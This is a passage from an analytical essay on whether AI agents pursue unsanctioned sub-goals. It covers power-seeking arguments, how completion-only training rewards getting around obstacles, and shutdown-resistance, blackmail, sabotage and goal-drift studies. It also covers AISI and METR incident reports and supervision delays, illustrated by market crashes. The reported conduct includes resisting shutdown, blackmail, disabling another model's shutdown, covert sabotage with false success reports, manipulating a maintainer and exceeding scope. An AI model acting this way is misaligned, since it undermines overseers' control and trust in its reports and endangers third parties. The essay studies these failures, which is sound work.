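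Tarsney (2025) defends part of the argument in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries open to it, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one option offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first option extends the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will even accept a small risk to get it. Survival usually increases power by this definition, because a living agent can generally get the same results as a dead one by doing nothing.

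Gallow had anticipated this kind of defence and objected that some definitions of power make it useful by definition, which makes the claim uninteresting. Tarsney replies that his results are elementary but not empty, since they imply that agents would give something up or take risks to gain power. But he concedes that one real choice rarely leaves open everything another does, because almost every choice rules something out.

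Having more options in one direction doesn't necessarily make an agent more likely to go that way. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives an agent a 1/2 chance of a first outcome, a 1/3 chance of a second and a 1/6 chance of a third. Going down lets it choose between two lotteries, with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, or of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. An agent with random preferences still goes down only half the time, because any agent that prefers the first outcome to the second should go up, and the extra lottery appeals only to agents that would have gone down anyway. Tarsney concludes that power often fails to rank an agent's options unless we know something about its goals. He also concludes that the argument that agents will seek power is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which is true of very little that agents do today.

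According to Tarsney, Thorstad (2024) argues that the theorems from reinforcement learning do not show what they purport to show and do not strongly support fears of catastrophe. Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require it, because giving up a goal is different from having a goal and failing to take the means to it. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that the argument for instrumental convergence needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

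*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that agents have several goals and aren't always willing to sacrifice the others for one of them. A defender of the argument could answer, as Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) suggests, that an agent can combine conflicting goals in a single utility function that weights each one. This makes the agent consistent, but whether it will seek power still depends on the weights. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare such agents to nation-states, which seek power without obliterating all their competitors, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

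The critics are right that usefulness alone doesn't show that an agent will seize power. But they are mainly arguing about catastrophe, and an unspecified sub-goal can be much smaller than that. An agent that cares about the fate of humanity could still try to get an administrator's password if it gave too little weight to the company's rules on one occasion. If this happened in one run out of a thousand, about 30 of the 30,000 agents that Anthropic had running at a time in August 2026 would be doing it. The real rate can't be derived from the theorems because it depends on the agents' goals and habits, which training largely determines.

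### How training rewards persistence

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and a grader scores each attempt, often automatically. The training algorithm then makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. Suppose the grader gives 1 if the task is complete and 0 otherwise. An agent that stops and honestly reports that it can't continue gets 0, the same score as one that botches the task.

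Suppose a coding agent often runs into a permission error during training, where a completed task scores 1 and any other outcome scores 0. At first the agent stops and reports the error 90% of the time and tries a workaround the other 10%. The workaround completes the task in 3 cases out of 10, so the average score is 0.03. Stopping scores 0.03 below that average, while the workaround scores 0.27 above it on average. Standard algorithms adjust the model according to this difference, so workarounds become more common. Once the agent tries them half the time, the average has risen to 0.15, and stopping now scores 0.15 below it. Training keeps making workarounds more common until the agent hardly ever stops.

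The agent doesn't have to reason that access is useful for many goals or plan beyond the next command. Whether the workaround was permitted doesn't matter unless the grader checks.

Training on impossible tasks does not correct this if the grader gives no credit for stopping. Every attempt then scores 0, so none is better or worse than the average, and the model learns nothing from the task.

Even if a designer gives full marks for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, an agent will learn to persist if impossible tasks are rare, except where the signs of impossibility are clear. Let *q* be the probability, given what the agent has seen, that the task is impossible, and let *s* be the agent's chance of success if the task is possible. Reporting then scores *q* on average, and continuing scores (1 − *q*) × *s*. If *s* is one half, reporting scores higher only when *q* exceeds one third.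 If one training task in twenty is impossible and the agent has no other evidence, reporting scores 0.05 on average and continuing scores 0.475.

Much of this persistence is welcome, since a principal wants an agent to try a second command when the first one fails. But obstacles in training are mostly faults, such as a missing library or a broken test, while some obstacles in a company are deliberate. The error message can be nearly the same whether a file won't open because of a bug or because the agent isn't allowed to read it. An agent that has learned to get around the bug may try to get around the restriction too.

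The rest of the training affects how strong the habit becomes. Designers can penalise forbidden workarounds and the use of time and computing power, or reward the agent for asking questions. They also train models on examples of people who refuse or ask for help. The calculation shows only the direction in which rewarding completion alone will shift an agent's behaviour. OpenAI has remarked on persistence in its own models. The account is also less general than the planning argument, because it explains why an agent would look for a way around an obstacle but not why it would acquire resources or access in advance.

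### Where the predictions differ

We can tell the two explanations apart by when an unwanted sub-goal appears. If planning is responsible, the cloud agent might request administrator rights on Friday evening, before anything has gone wrong, because they could be useful later. If trained persistence is responsible, it will not request them until a command fails. An agent with an incomplete goal might never request them, and delete the backups with the access it already has.

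The explanations also differ on what an agent does when a sub-goal stops being useful. A planner that learns that the remaining savings are impossible should stop looking for access, though it may continue if it sees even a slight chance. A persistent agent may keep trying even after writing in its own notes that nothing will work. Impossible tasks are therefore a good way to test the explanations, provided the agent has clear evidence that the tasks are impossible.

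Resistance to shutdown may also come from either planning or a trained habit. A planner has a reason to resist if shutdown would leave its task unfinished, but little reason if the task is done or a copy will take over. It also has a reason to accept shutdown if it is unsure what its principal wants, an idea the off-switch game formalizes. If the resistance is a trained habit, it should depend more on whether the notice arrives mid-task and resembles the obstacles the agent met in training. Experiments can vary these details to help separate the two causes, which can't be done just by counting how often agents resist.

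The two accounts also differ on the effect of greater ability. On Bostrom's account, unwanted sub-goals should become more common as models improve, at least on long tasks, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise which sub-goals are useful. If training is the cause, two equally able models could behave very differently because one company rewarded stopping and the other didn't.

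A single agent may show both patterns. Long tasks are hard to complete without planning, so a grader that rewards completion will also reward good plans. Turner and colleagues note that reinforcement learning is meant to move learned policies towards the optimal ones their theorem describes. An agent might first learn to try another door whenever one is locked, and later learn to get the keys beforehand because that saves time. Adding training tasks that reward stopping should weaken the habit of trying other doors. It would have less effect on planning ahead, because an agent that obtained the access on Friday may never reach the point where stopping is the correct answer.

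## Evidence of unspecified sub-goals in current agents

Experiments can show what makes an agent pursue an aim its principal would reject, but their scenarios are artificial. Incidents from live tests and ordinary work don't have that problem, but their causes are harder to establish because usually nobody has rerun the same task under different conditions.

### Resisting shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, gave AI models a series of maths problems. Each model ran a command to request the next problem, and partway through was warned that the next request would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer further problems anyway. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that, of the thirteen models Palisade tested, the three most capable (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and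 95% of the time.

Thorstad finds these rates unsurprising, since the models were told to finish a task and had no reason to think that shutdown mattered more. When Palisade added an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time under a clearer instruction to accept shutdown even if it interrupted the task. Its resistance fell to 2% when Palisade added that the instruction took priority over all others.

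Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives a different result for Grok 4, whose resistance to shutdown rose from 93% to 97% under stricter prompting. Palisade varied both the wording of the instruction and its place in the prompt, which may explain the difference. Its researchers considered ambiguous instructions as a cause of the resistance but thought they "can't be the whole explanation".

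Researchers on Google DeepMind's interpretability team think ambiguous instructions explain much of this resistance to shutdown. They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, a stricter standard than Palisade's. With no instruction about shutdown, the model complied in 7% of episodes. When they told it beforehand to allow a shutdown, it complied in 84%. When they made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths problems and explained what complying would involve, it complied in all 1,000 episodes. It still did so when they told it that a newer model would replace it. The same instructions removed the resistance in o3 and o4-mini.

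The DeepMind team also moved the shutdown to after the maths problems, and all three models complied every time. An agent with a goal of survival would have had just as much reason to resist after the problems as during them, but an agent whose only goal was to finish them would have had none. The result is therefore better explained by a sub-goal that comes from the task. It doesn't show whether the models planned their resistance or had learned in training to get past obstacles, because neither would lead them to resist once the task was done.

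Summerfield and colleagues suspect that the cover story makes an ordinary result sound alarming. A model told both to answer as many problems as possible and to shut itself down has conflicting instructions, and it sometimes follows the wrong one. They compare this to telling a model to recommend one dessert while also informing it that another is better, where nobody would see a threat to humanity if the model wavered between the two.

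That seems right about the cause, but it doesn't make the behaviour acceptable. When Grok 4 prevented a shutdown that Palisade had told it to allow, it pursued an aim that its principal had explicitly rejected. Thorstad gives further reasons for caution: the models weren't doing anything harmful when the warning came, Palisade studied a single task, and most of the resistance that remained under the clearer instructions came from one model. These are strong objections to predicting that future agents will resist shutdown while causing a catastrophe, which is Thorstad's subject, but weaker objections to the claim that some agents sometimes ignore an order to stop.

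The behavior in a later experiment is harder to attribute to a conflict with the task. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes tests by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which an agent could save another model from shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a history of positive interactions with the other model. A Google DeepMind team had found that models hardly ever schemed to preserve themselves unless the prompt stressed the importance of their goal, which companies' real prompts almost never do. But Song, whose team ran the Berkeley and Santa Cruz tests, told Fortune that her prompts didn't stress it either. The friendly history may still have led the model to treat loyalty as the point of the scenario.

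### Blackmail in a fictional company

In Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude read fictional company emails that implied a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic tested 16 models. Its main finding, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, was that models from all developers sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets "when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals".

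Critics object to the words "the only way". Summerfield and colleagues point out that, according to the study's own supplementary material, the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They distinguish capability (whether a model can do something) from propensity (whether it tends to). The study showed that models can blackmail people, but it provided little evidence of how often they would do so at work.

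They make the same complaint about much of this research. Many studies have no control condition and implicitly compare models with perfect behaviour, although any system whose output is partly random will sometimes misbehave. Some of the best-known evidence is anecdotal. In one story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and deceived him, but a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing. They do accept that o3 often cheated at chess, because it tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74% of its games.

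Anthropic later investigated why its models blackmailed people, and its explanation partly supports the critics. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour and concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible. Nearly all of that safety training was chat without tools, so it didn't cover agents acting on their own. The researchers think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved like the AIs in the fiction it had learned from.

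Two experiments support this explanation. In one, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In the other, the researchers trained a model on documents about how Claude should behave and stories about well-behaved AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. If this explanation is right, the blackmail was closer to imitation than to a plan that any rational agent would form or a habit learned by completing tasks.

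According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic says that every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on the original evaluation. That score may not reflect behaviour in other situations, because Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios similar to the evaluation could lower the score without improving behaviour elsewhere. Such training brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but the model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't have that training.

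In a follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested other scenarios, including one that put an agent in charge of a simulated research project whose leader had overruled its objections to an experiment. They ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run, it changed the experiment so that it did nothing, reported that the run had succeeded, and admitted the change only when the project leader asked direct questions. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once, and the other ten models never did.

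Agents often interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, delayed or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of its 20 runs but told the team. The leader would have rejected this too, though a team can undo a change it knows about.

These rates are rough. By Lynch and colleagues' method for calculating error bars, 11 covert runs out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from 34% to 74%, and none out of 20 with a rate of up to 16%. They also looked for scenarios that would produce failures, and adjusted this one while testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so the results can't be used to rank the models. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini's output included a remark that the situation might be a test. It sabotaged the experiment covertly in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, too small a difference to show whether the suspicion affected its behavior.

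Another of their scenarios shows that an agent can pursue a sub-goal that its principal would reject but many other people would prefer to obedience. An agent running GPT-5.5 on a company founder's laptop finds that he is hiding from his investors a $35,000 payment to himself. In some runs, the agent helped him conceal the payment. In another, it warned the investors after he had told it to stop acting.

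### Losing the goal during a run

In these scenarios the conflict is present from the start or arrives in a single message. Goal drift is more gradual. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested goal drift by having a model manage a simulated investment fund with a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. Each round represented three months of trading. News articles and emails from stakeholders pushed the agent towards a competing goal, such as profit, but none of them contained an instruction to change goals.

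The researchers scored drift by comparing two runs, one with the pressure and one without. If an agent put 80% of its available money into suitable companies without the pressure and 60% with it, its drift score was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift, and 1 is the maximum. The researchers repeated each comparison with 20 random variations.

When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to make a profit. A more forceful prompt, which called this the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other goal, significantly reduced drift in every case. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. All four models date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents.

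Part of this drift may have been reasonable. A human fund manager who received repeated complaints from stakeholders might conclude that the firm's priorities had changed, and the plain prompt gave no instructions for that case. The effect of the forceful prompt fits this explanation, and clearer instructions similarly reduced resistance to shutdown.

Another version of the experiment is harder to explain that way. The agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, and then return to cutting emissions. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agent drifted, even when nobody pressured it. Arike and colleagues connect this to a growing tendency to repeat patterns already in the text, which here included many rounds of the agent's own profitable trades.

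An agent can also lose part of its instructions. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) describes an assistant with a standing rule never to send email outside the company. At first, the assistant refuses to send a contract to an outside lawyer. Later the harness summarises the older part of the conversation to save space, and the summary leaves out the rule. When the user repeats the request, the assistant sends the contract.

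Chen measured how often this happens by giving seven models nine tasks, each with a rule and a later request that would break it. None of the models broke a rule while the full history was visible. After the history was summarized once, they broke the rule in 30% of episodes. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5, 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and zero for GLM-5.1. When given no rule, the models took the action it would have forbidden 47% of the time, because most of the requests were ordinary ones that only a company policy would rule out.

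Several comparisons show that models broke the rule because it was missing from the summary. GLM-5.1 obeyed the rule throughout a long unsummarised history, broke it 60% of the time after reading a summary that omitted it, and never broke it after Chen put it back. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 seemed unaffected by summarisation when it read its own summaries, but it broke the rules 53% of the time when Chen gave it summaries by DeepSeek's model.

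Chen's result applies more to local rules than to basic safety. After summarising, violations of arbitrary company policies, such as a spending limit, rose by 50 percentage points. Violations of rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6 points. Violations didn't increase for rules in the system message, which holds standing instructions that harnesses usually preserve. Chen also made the summaries very short and ended every episode with a request that the rule forbade, so the 30% figure isn't an estimate for ordinary work.

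The agent in Chen's example is doing what its user asked and hasn't developed a goal of its own. But it can no longer tell that the company has ruled out that action. This fits Sen Sharma and colleagues' proposal that a model repeatedly works out what to do from the text in its context.

### Unsanctioned actions on the live internet

On 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI had been running agents on two simulated computer networks, where each agent had to solve a security challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. The agents had access to the open internet so they could download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse, as it often does to measure the most a model can do.

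In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took actions against real people or organisations that nobody had authorised:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no resulting harm but concluded that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

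The table suggests that Mythos 5 overstepped in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%, but the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for using accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions belong to a single line of activity, so fewer agents came up with the idea on their own than the table implies.

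AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to the agents' persistence in looking for a way to solve the challenge. In some runs, an error in the prompt made this worse by leading the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. An agent trained to complete tasks rather than report failure might then be expected to look outside the scope. But the error can't be the whole cause, since some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. Nobody had told the agents not to manipulate people, an instruction that AISI had not thought necessary for models with safety training.

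One of Summerfield and colleagues' criticisms doesn't apply to this incident, because AISI wasn't trying to provoke misbehaviour. However, AISI acknowledges that it involved a small number of events under unusual conditions, and there was no comparison group with the filters on or with an explicit prohibition. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed similar incidents on the same day.

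A controlled simulation could supply the missing comparisons, but its results would also need careful interpretation. Suppose a newer model completed an attack that nobody had requested in 30% of simulated runs, and an older one did so in 6%. The difference could come partly or entirely from the newer model's greater ability, rather than a greater inclination to overstep, because a more capable model would complete more attacks even if both attempted them equally often. The rate of attempts would be a better measure of whether unwanted sub-goals become more common as models improve, as Bostrom's argument implies.

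### METR's 44 incidents

The broadest collection of incidents comes from METR, which assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers 16 February to 16 March. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, excluding tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

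METR scores each incident for overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, for instance by using resources it wasn't meant to have. Deception covers what the agent did to avoid detection or conceal evidence, such as lying to the user. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved some of both. In 5, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the record of its actions, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case.

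The collection can't show how often such incidents happen, because nobody knows how many runs it came from. METR took 18 incidents from its own capability tests, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, and two or more companies supplied the remaining 2 anonymously. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 appear in Anthropic's reports on its own models and 3 in a post by OpenAI. This split probably reflects how much each company publishes more than how its agents behave. METR also warns that companies may have missed or withheld much worse incidents.

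Some of the cheating is reward hacking, which overlaps with unspecified sub-goals but isn't the same thing. The scores also depend on judgment, since METR used another AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, to place each incident within its severity tier. The public descriptions are often only a few paragraphs long, which makes it hard to establish whether an agent "knowingly" exceeded its scope. Still, the list is good evidence that these failures happen outside scenarios designed to produce them and affect several companies' agents.

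### A wrong aim or a false belief?

Cybersecurity evaluations are an especially hard case because they ask an agent to attack the targets in an exercise. A mistake in the set-up could let the agent reach a real company's computers and break into them.

If the agent thought the company was part of the exercise, it was doing what the testers had asked but to the wrong computers, like the cloud agent that mistakes a customer database for test data. If it realised the company was real and carried on, its aim was wrong.

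The testers could rerun the evaluation in a sealed environment, with clear evidence that the target belonged to a real company, and see whether the agent stopped. But the agent might doubt the evidence because it suspected another test, as Gemini 3.1 Pro often did in the simulated research project.

AISI's incident is harder to explain innocently. The task was to solve a challenge on a simulated network, and manipulating a software maintainer went beyond that even if the agent thought he was fictional. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. The agent's attempt to make its earlier activity look harmless suggests that it expected somebody to object, but it may have expected this from a character in an exercise.

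After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, METR called for independent investigations into the root cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Researchers would read the complete records, run the same models in similar situations, and search the training data for signs that training had rewarded the behaviour. They might also train a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

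An agent may also be unsure whether its target is real. Suppose it is 90% confident that a company's server is part of the exercise. If it attacks, it accepts a one-in-ten chance of breaking into a real business, which hardly any principal would endorse when the agent could stop and ask. A false belief excuses an agent unless it had reason to doubt the belief and went ahead without checking. An agent that does this takes a risk its principal would have rejected, even if the server turns out to be simulated.

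## When an agent acts faster than anyone can supervise

A supervisor needs time to stop an agent from pursuing an unwanted sub-goal or to correct its mistake. The supervision delay is the time from a harmful action to an effective stop. An agent has acted too fast for its supervisor if the harm becomes irreversible within that delay.

Whether an agent is too fast therefore depends on its surroundings as well as on the agent. Suppose the cloud agent deletes a customer database at 2 a.m. on Saturday, and the company discovers the deletion at 9:35. The company can recover the data if the provider keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours, but not if the provider erases them at once.

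The delay has four parts:

- Noticing is the time until somebody sees that something is wrong. An engineer opens her laptop at 9 a.m., seven hours after the deletion.
- Understanding is the time it takes to find out what is happening. She needs 20 minutes to trace the missing database to the agent and see what it is doing now.
- Deciding means choosing a response and getting permission for it. She spends ten minutes persuading the finance director to halt the project.
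- Intervening lasts until the stop takes effect. Revoking the agent's access and cancelling the commands it has already queued takes another five minutes.

Noticing the problem accounts for 92% of this delay, so a better off switch would save the company five minutes at most. Noticing can take much longer than a night. The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 went undetected for six days.

A supervisor cannot undo an irreversible action, however quickly they react, so the check has to come before the action. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a legal analysis, therefore calls for real-time controls on agents that perform irreversible actions, such as a confirmation prompt before any high-impact action.

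### Three meanings of "too fast"

People use "too fast" for three different problems: the agent leaves too little time between actions for anyone to step in, it takes more actions than anyone can read, and it produces work that nobody can understand in the time available.

An agent that deletes 300 volumes in a minute makes a deletion every fifth of a second, so someone watching live would see the first one and have no chance of preventing the second. Several slower agents can also overwhelm a supervisor. If 20 agents each act once every two minutes, a supervisor could comfortably follow any one of them, but together they produce an action every six seconds. Even a single action by a single agent can be too complex to supervise. If an agent spends the whole weekend on a plan to move the company's databases, and an engineer has 15 minutes on Monday to approve it, she can't check the plan even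 though the agent worked slowly.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how agents generate intermediate actions and outputs faster than their users can meaningfully review them. The information needed for that review is also scattered across the agent's reasoning, plans, tool calls and exchanges with other components, and some of it changes or disappears. Even a simple question, such as why the agent changed its plan, can be effectively impossible to answer.

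Mitchell and colleagues also argue that the work of overseeing automation wears down the attention and expertise it requires. If so, understanding will take longer as the months pass, even if the agent stays the same. Theirs is a position paper, and much of its support comes from older kinds of automation and from developers' own reports, so the size of this effect in people who supervise agents is uncertain. (Studies of human reviewers give more direct evidence on how well they catch errors.)

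Whether slowing an agent down helps depends on which problem a company has. A ten-second delay between actions gives a watching supervisor time to object, but it doesn't help an engineer who needs three hours to understand a plan.

### Counting what gets through

If an agent repeats a harmful action at a steady rate, the number of harmful actions it takes before it is stopped is the rate multiplied by the supervision delay. An agent that takes 30 such actions an hour will take 60 if the delay is two hours. Twenty agents making the same mistake will take 1,200. Halving either the rate or the delay halves the total.

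An exception to the formula is when a single action does all the damage, because the rate then hardly matters. An agent that deletes the only copy of a database does that harm in one step, whether it takes its next step a second later or the next day.

Suppose 20 agents each produce 30 consequential actions an hour, and one reviewer needs a minute to check each action. The agents produce 600 actions an hour and she can check 60, or one in ten. Her backlog grows for as long as the agents keep working at this rate. After an eight-hour day it reaches 4,320 actions, which would take her nine more working days to clear even if the agents stopped.

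How well the supervisor can monitor the agent depends on the order in which she checks its actions. If she starts with the oldest, she reaches the last action of the first hour nine hours after it happened, and she keeps falling further behind. If she picks actions at random and skips the rest, she sees the ones she checks soon after they happen, but she has a 90% chance of missing any particular action. An agent that keeps making the same mistake will make it ten times, on average, before she first sees it, and she has about a 10% chance of missing the first 22. These figures assume that she never takes a break or makes an error.

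Ten reviewers would only just match the average rate, which isn't enough because work arrives unevenly and reviewers can't use quiet periods to check actions that haven't happened yet. In the simplest model of a queue, where arrivals and review times both vary at random, the average wait in hours, including the review itself, is 1 / (capacity − arrival rate), with both rates measured per hour. If a reviewer can check 60 actions an hour, the average wait is ten minutes when 54 arrive each hour and 60 minutes when 59 do.

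*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action as agents carry out longer sequences of actions. It recommends requiring human decisions only at defined points, chosen by each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. In the example, if only one action in 20 needed the reviewer's decision, she would receive 30 an hour and could keep up. This works only if someone can identify those actions in advance.

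A company can also clear the backlog by reviewing less. *AI Agents Under EU Law* warns that organisations have a reason to narrow the scope of review when it becomes a bottleneck. It also cites a legal analysis by Fink, who worries that the human overseer will become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures that the overseer couldn't realistically have prevented. A reviewer who signs off 600 actions an hour but reads only 60 is in that position.

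### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets had these problems long before AI agents did, and official investigators reconstructed two of the failures almost minute by minute. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices, already down on the day, fell another 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The joint report by the two US market regulators, the SEC and CFTC, traces the crash to a mutual fund company's decision to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 index of large American companies and were worth about $4.1 billion in total. The sale began at 2:32 p.m., according to an edited summary of the report in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

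The fund company used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. When the same company had sold on this scale before, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. This time the whole sale took about 20 minutes. Part of the reason was a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and resold them to one another. This increased the volume, so the program sold faster.

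The contract's price fell about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41. It then fell another 1.7% in 15 seconds, during which high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. In Senate testimony on behalf of the exchange's operator, CME, Duffy (2010) described a drop of 12.75 points in about half a second at the end of this fall. At 2:45:28, that drop triggered an automatic rule that paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to rise.

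A half-second fall was too fast for any person to notice, understand and stop. The exchange's rule could stop it because the price movement alone triggered the rule, without anyone having to understand the fall first.

The outcome in individual shares was less encouraging. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had their own automatic pauses, which went off at about 2:45. To decide whether to resume, people at those firms considered whether the prices were real or a data error, whether their systems could cope with the volume, and whether the exchanges might later cancel their trades. Some feared a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet. A significant number of these firms withdrew from the market, which left so few buyers and sellers that some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m., after people had time to check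 their data and systems.

Automated systems detected the problem and intervened in moments, while people took up to 15 minutes to understand it and decide what to do. The pauses protected each firm but made the market worse, because so many firms paused at once.

After the market closed, the exchanges undid some of the damage by cancelling over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Sales at half the earlier price did not qualify. Regulators later introduced circuit breakers, which pause trading in a share after a sharp move.

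The crash had causes other than speed. *The Flash Crash*, a study that used the exchange's detailed trading records, concludes that high-frequency traders didn't cause it and traded on 6 May as they had on the three days before. It points to a large, short-lived imbalance between sellers and buyers. The regulators' account is compatible with this, since it begins with an instruction that left out price. The market moved too fast for anyone to correct that omission during the worst of the fall.

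### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The second case is a better example of supervision failing, because people noticed the problem early and still couldn't stop it. Knight Capital was a brokerage that handled roughly a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what went wrong, though Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

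In the last days of July 2012, Knight installed new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one, and nobody checked. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that had once switched it on. The old function was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares, without testing the function again, so the function would now keep sending orders past that point.

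On 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have. It lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

Knight had a chance to notice the fault before the market opened at 9:30, because from 8:01 an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the old function. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account, but that account held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where this one came from. The tool they used to monitor risk didn't display the firm's limits, sent no automatic alerts, and became inaccurate when trading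 was heavy.

Deciding what to do was difficult because Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and the SEC faulted it for giving technical staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The staff tried to repair the system while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too and increased the losses.

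Staff could have disconnected the system without knowing what was wrong with it. At the average rate of loss, a rule requiring them to do so after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million. An automatic control could have acted sooner. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block orders.

### How far the trading cases carry over

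Supervision is delayed for the same reasons whatever is causing the harm. An engineer who finds databases disappearing must work out, as Knight's staff had to, which system is responsible, whether she may switch it off, and whether doing so will make things worse. The trading cases are evidence that competent organisations can take 15 to 45 minutes to answer these questions, even when they are paying full attention.

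Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second, while a language model usually needs seconds to produce one tool call. The difference in speed is smaller than it looks, because a single tool call can run a short program that deletes a thousand files.

Knight's failure was also easy to describe, because the router repeated one simple action and the harm could be measured in dollars. The SEC notes that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control would have exposed the fault. An agent that chooses its own actions may send an email, edit a file and then delete a volume, all ordinary actions. A company can't use a single number to tell the deletions it wants from those it doesn't, so it is harder to write a rule as simple as the exchange's five-second pause.

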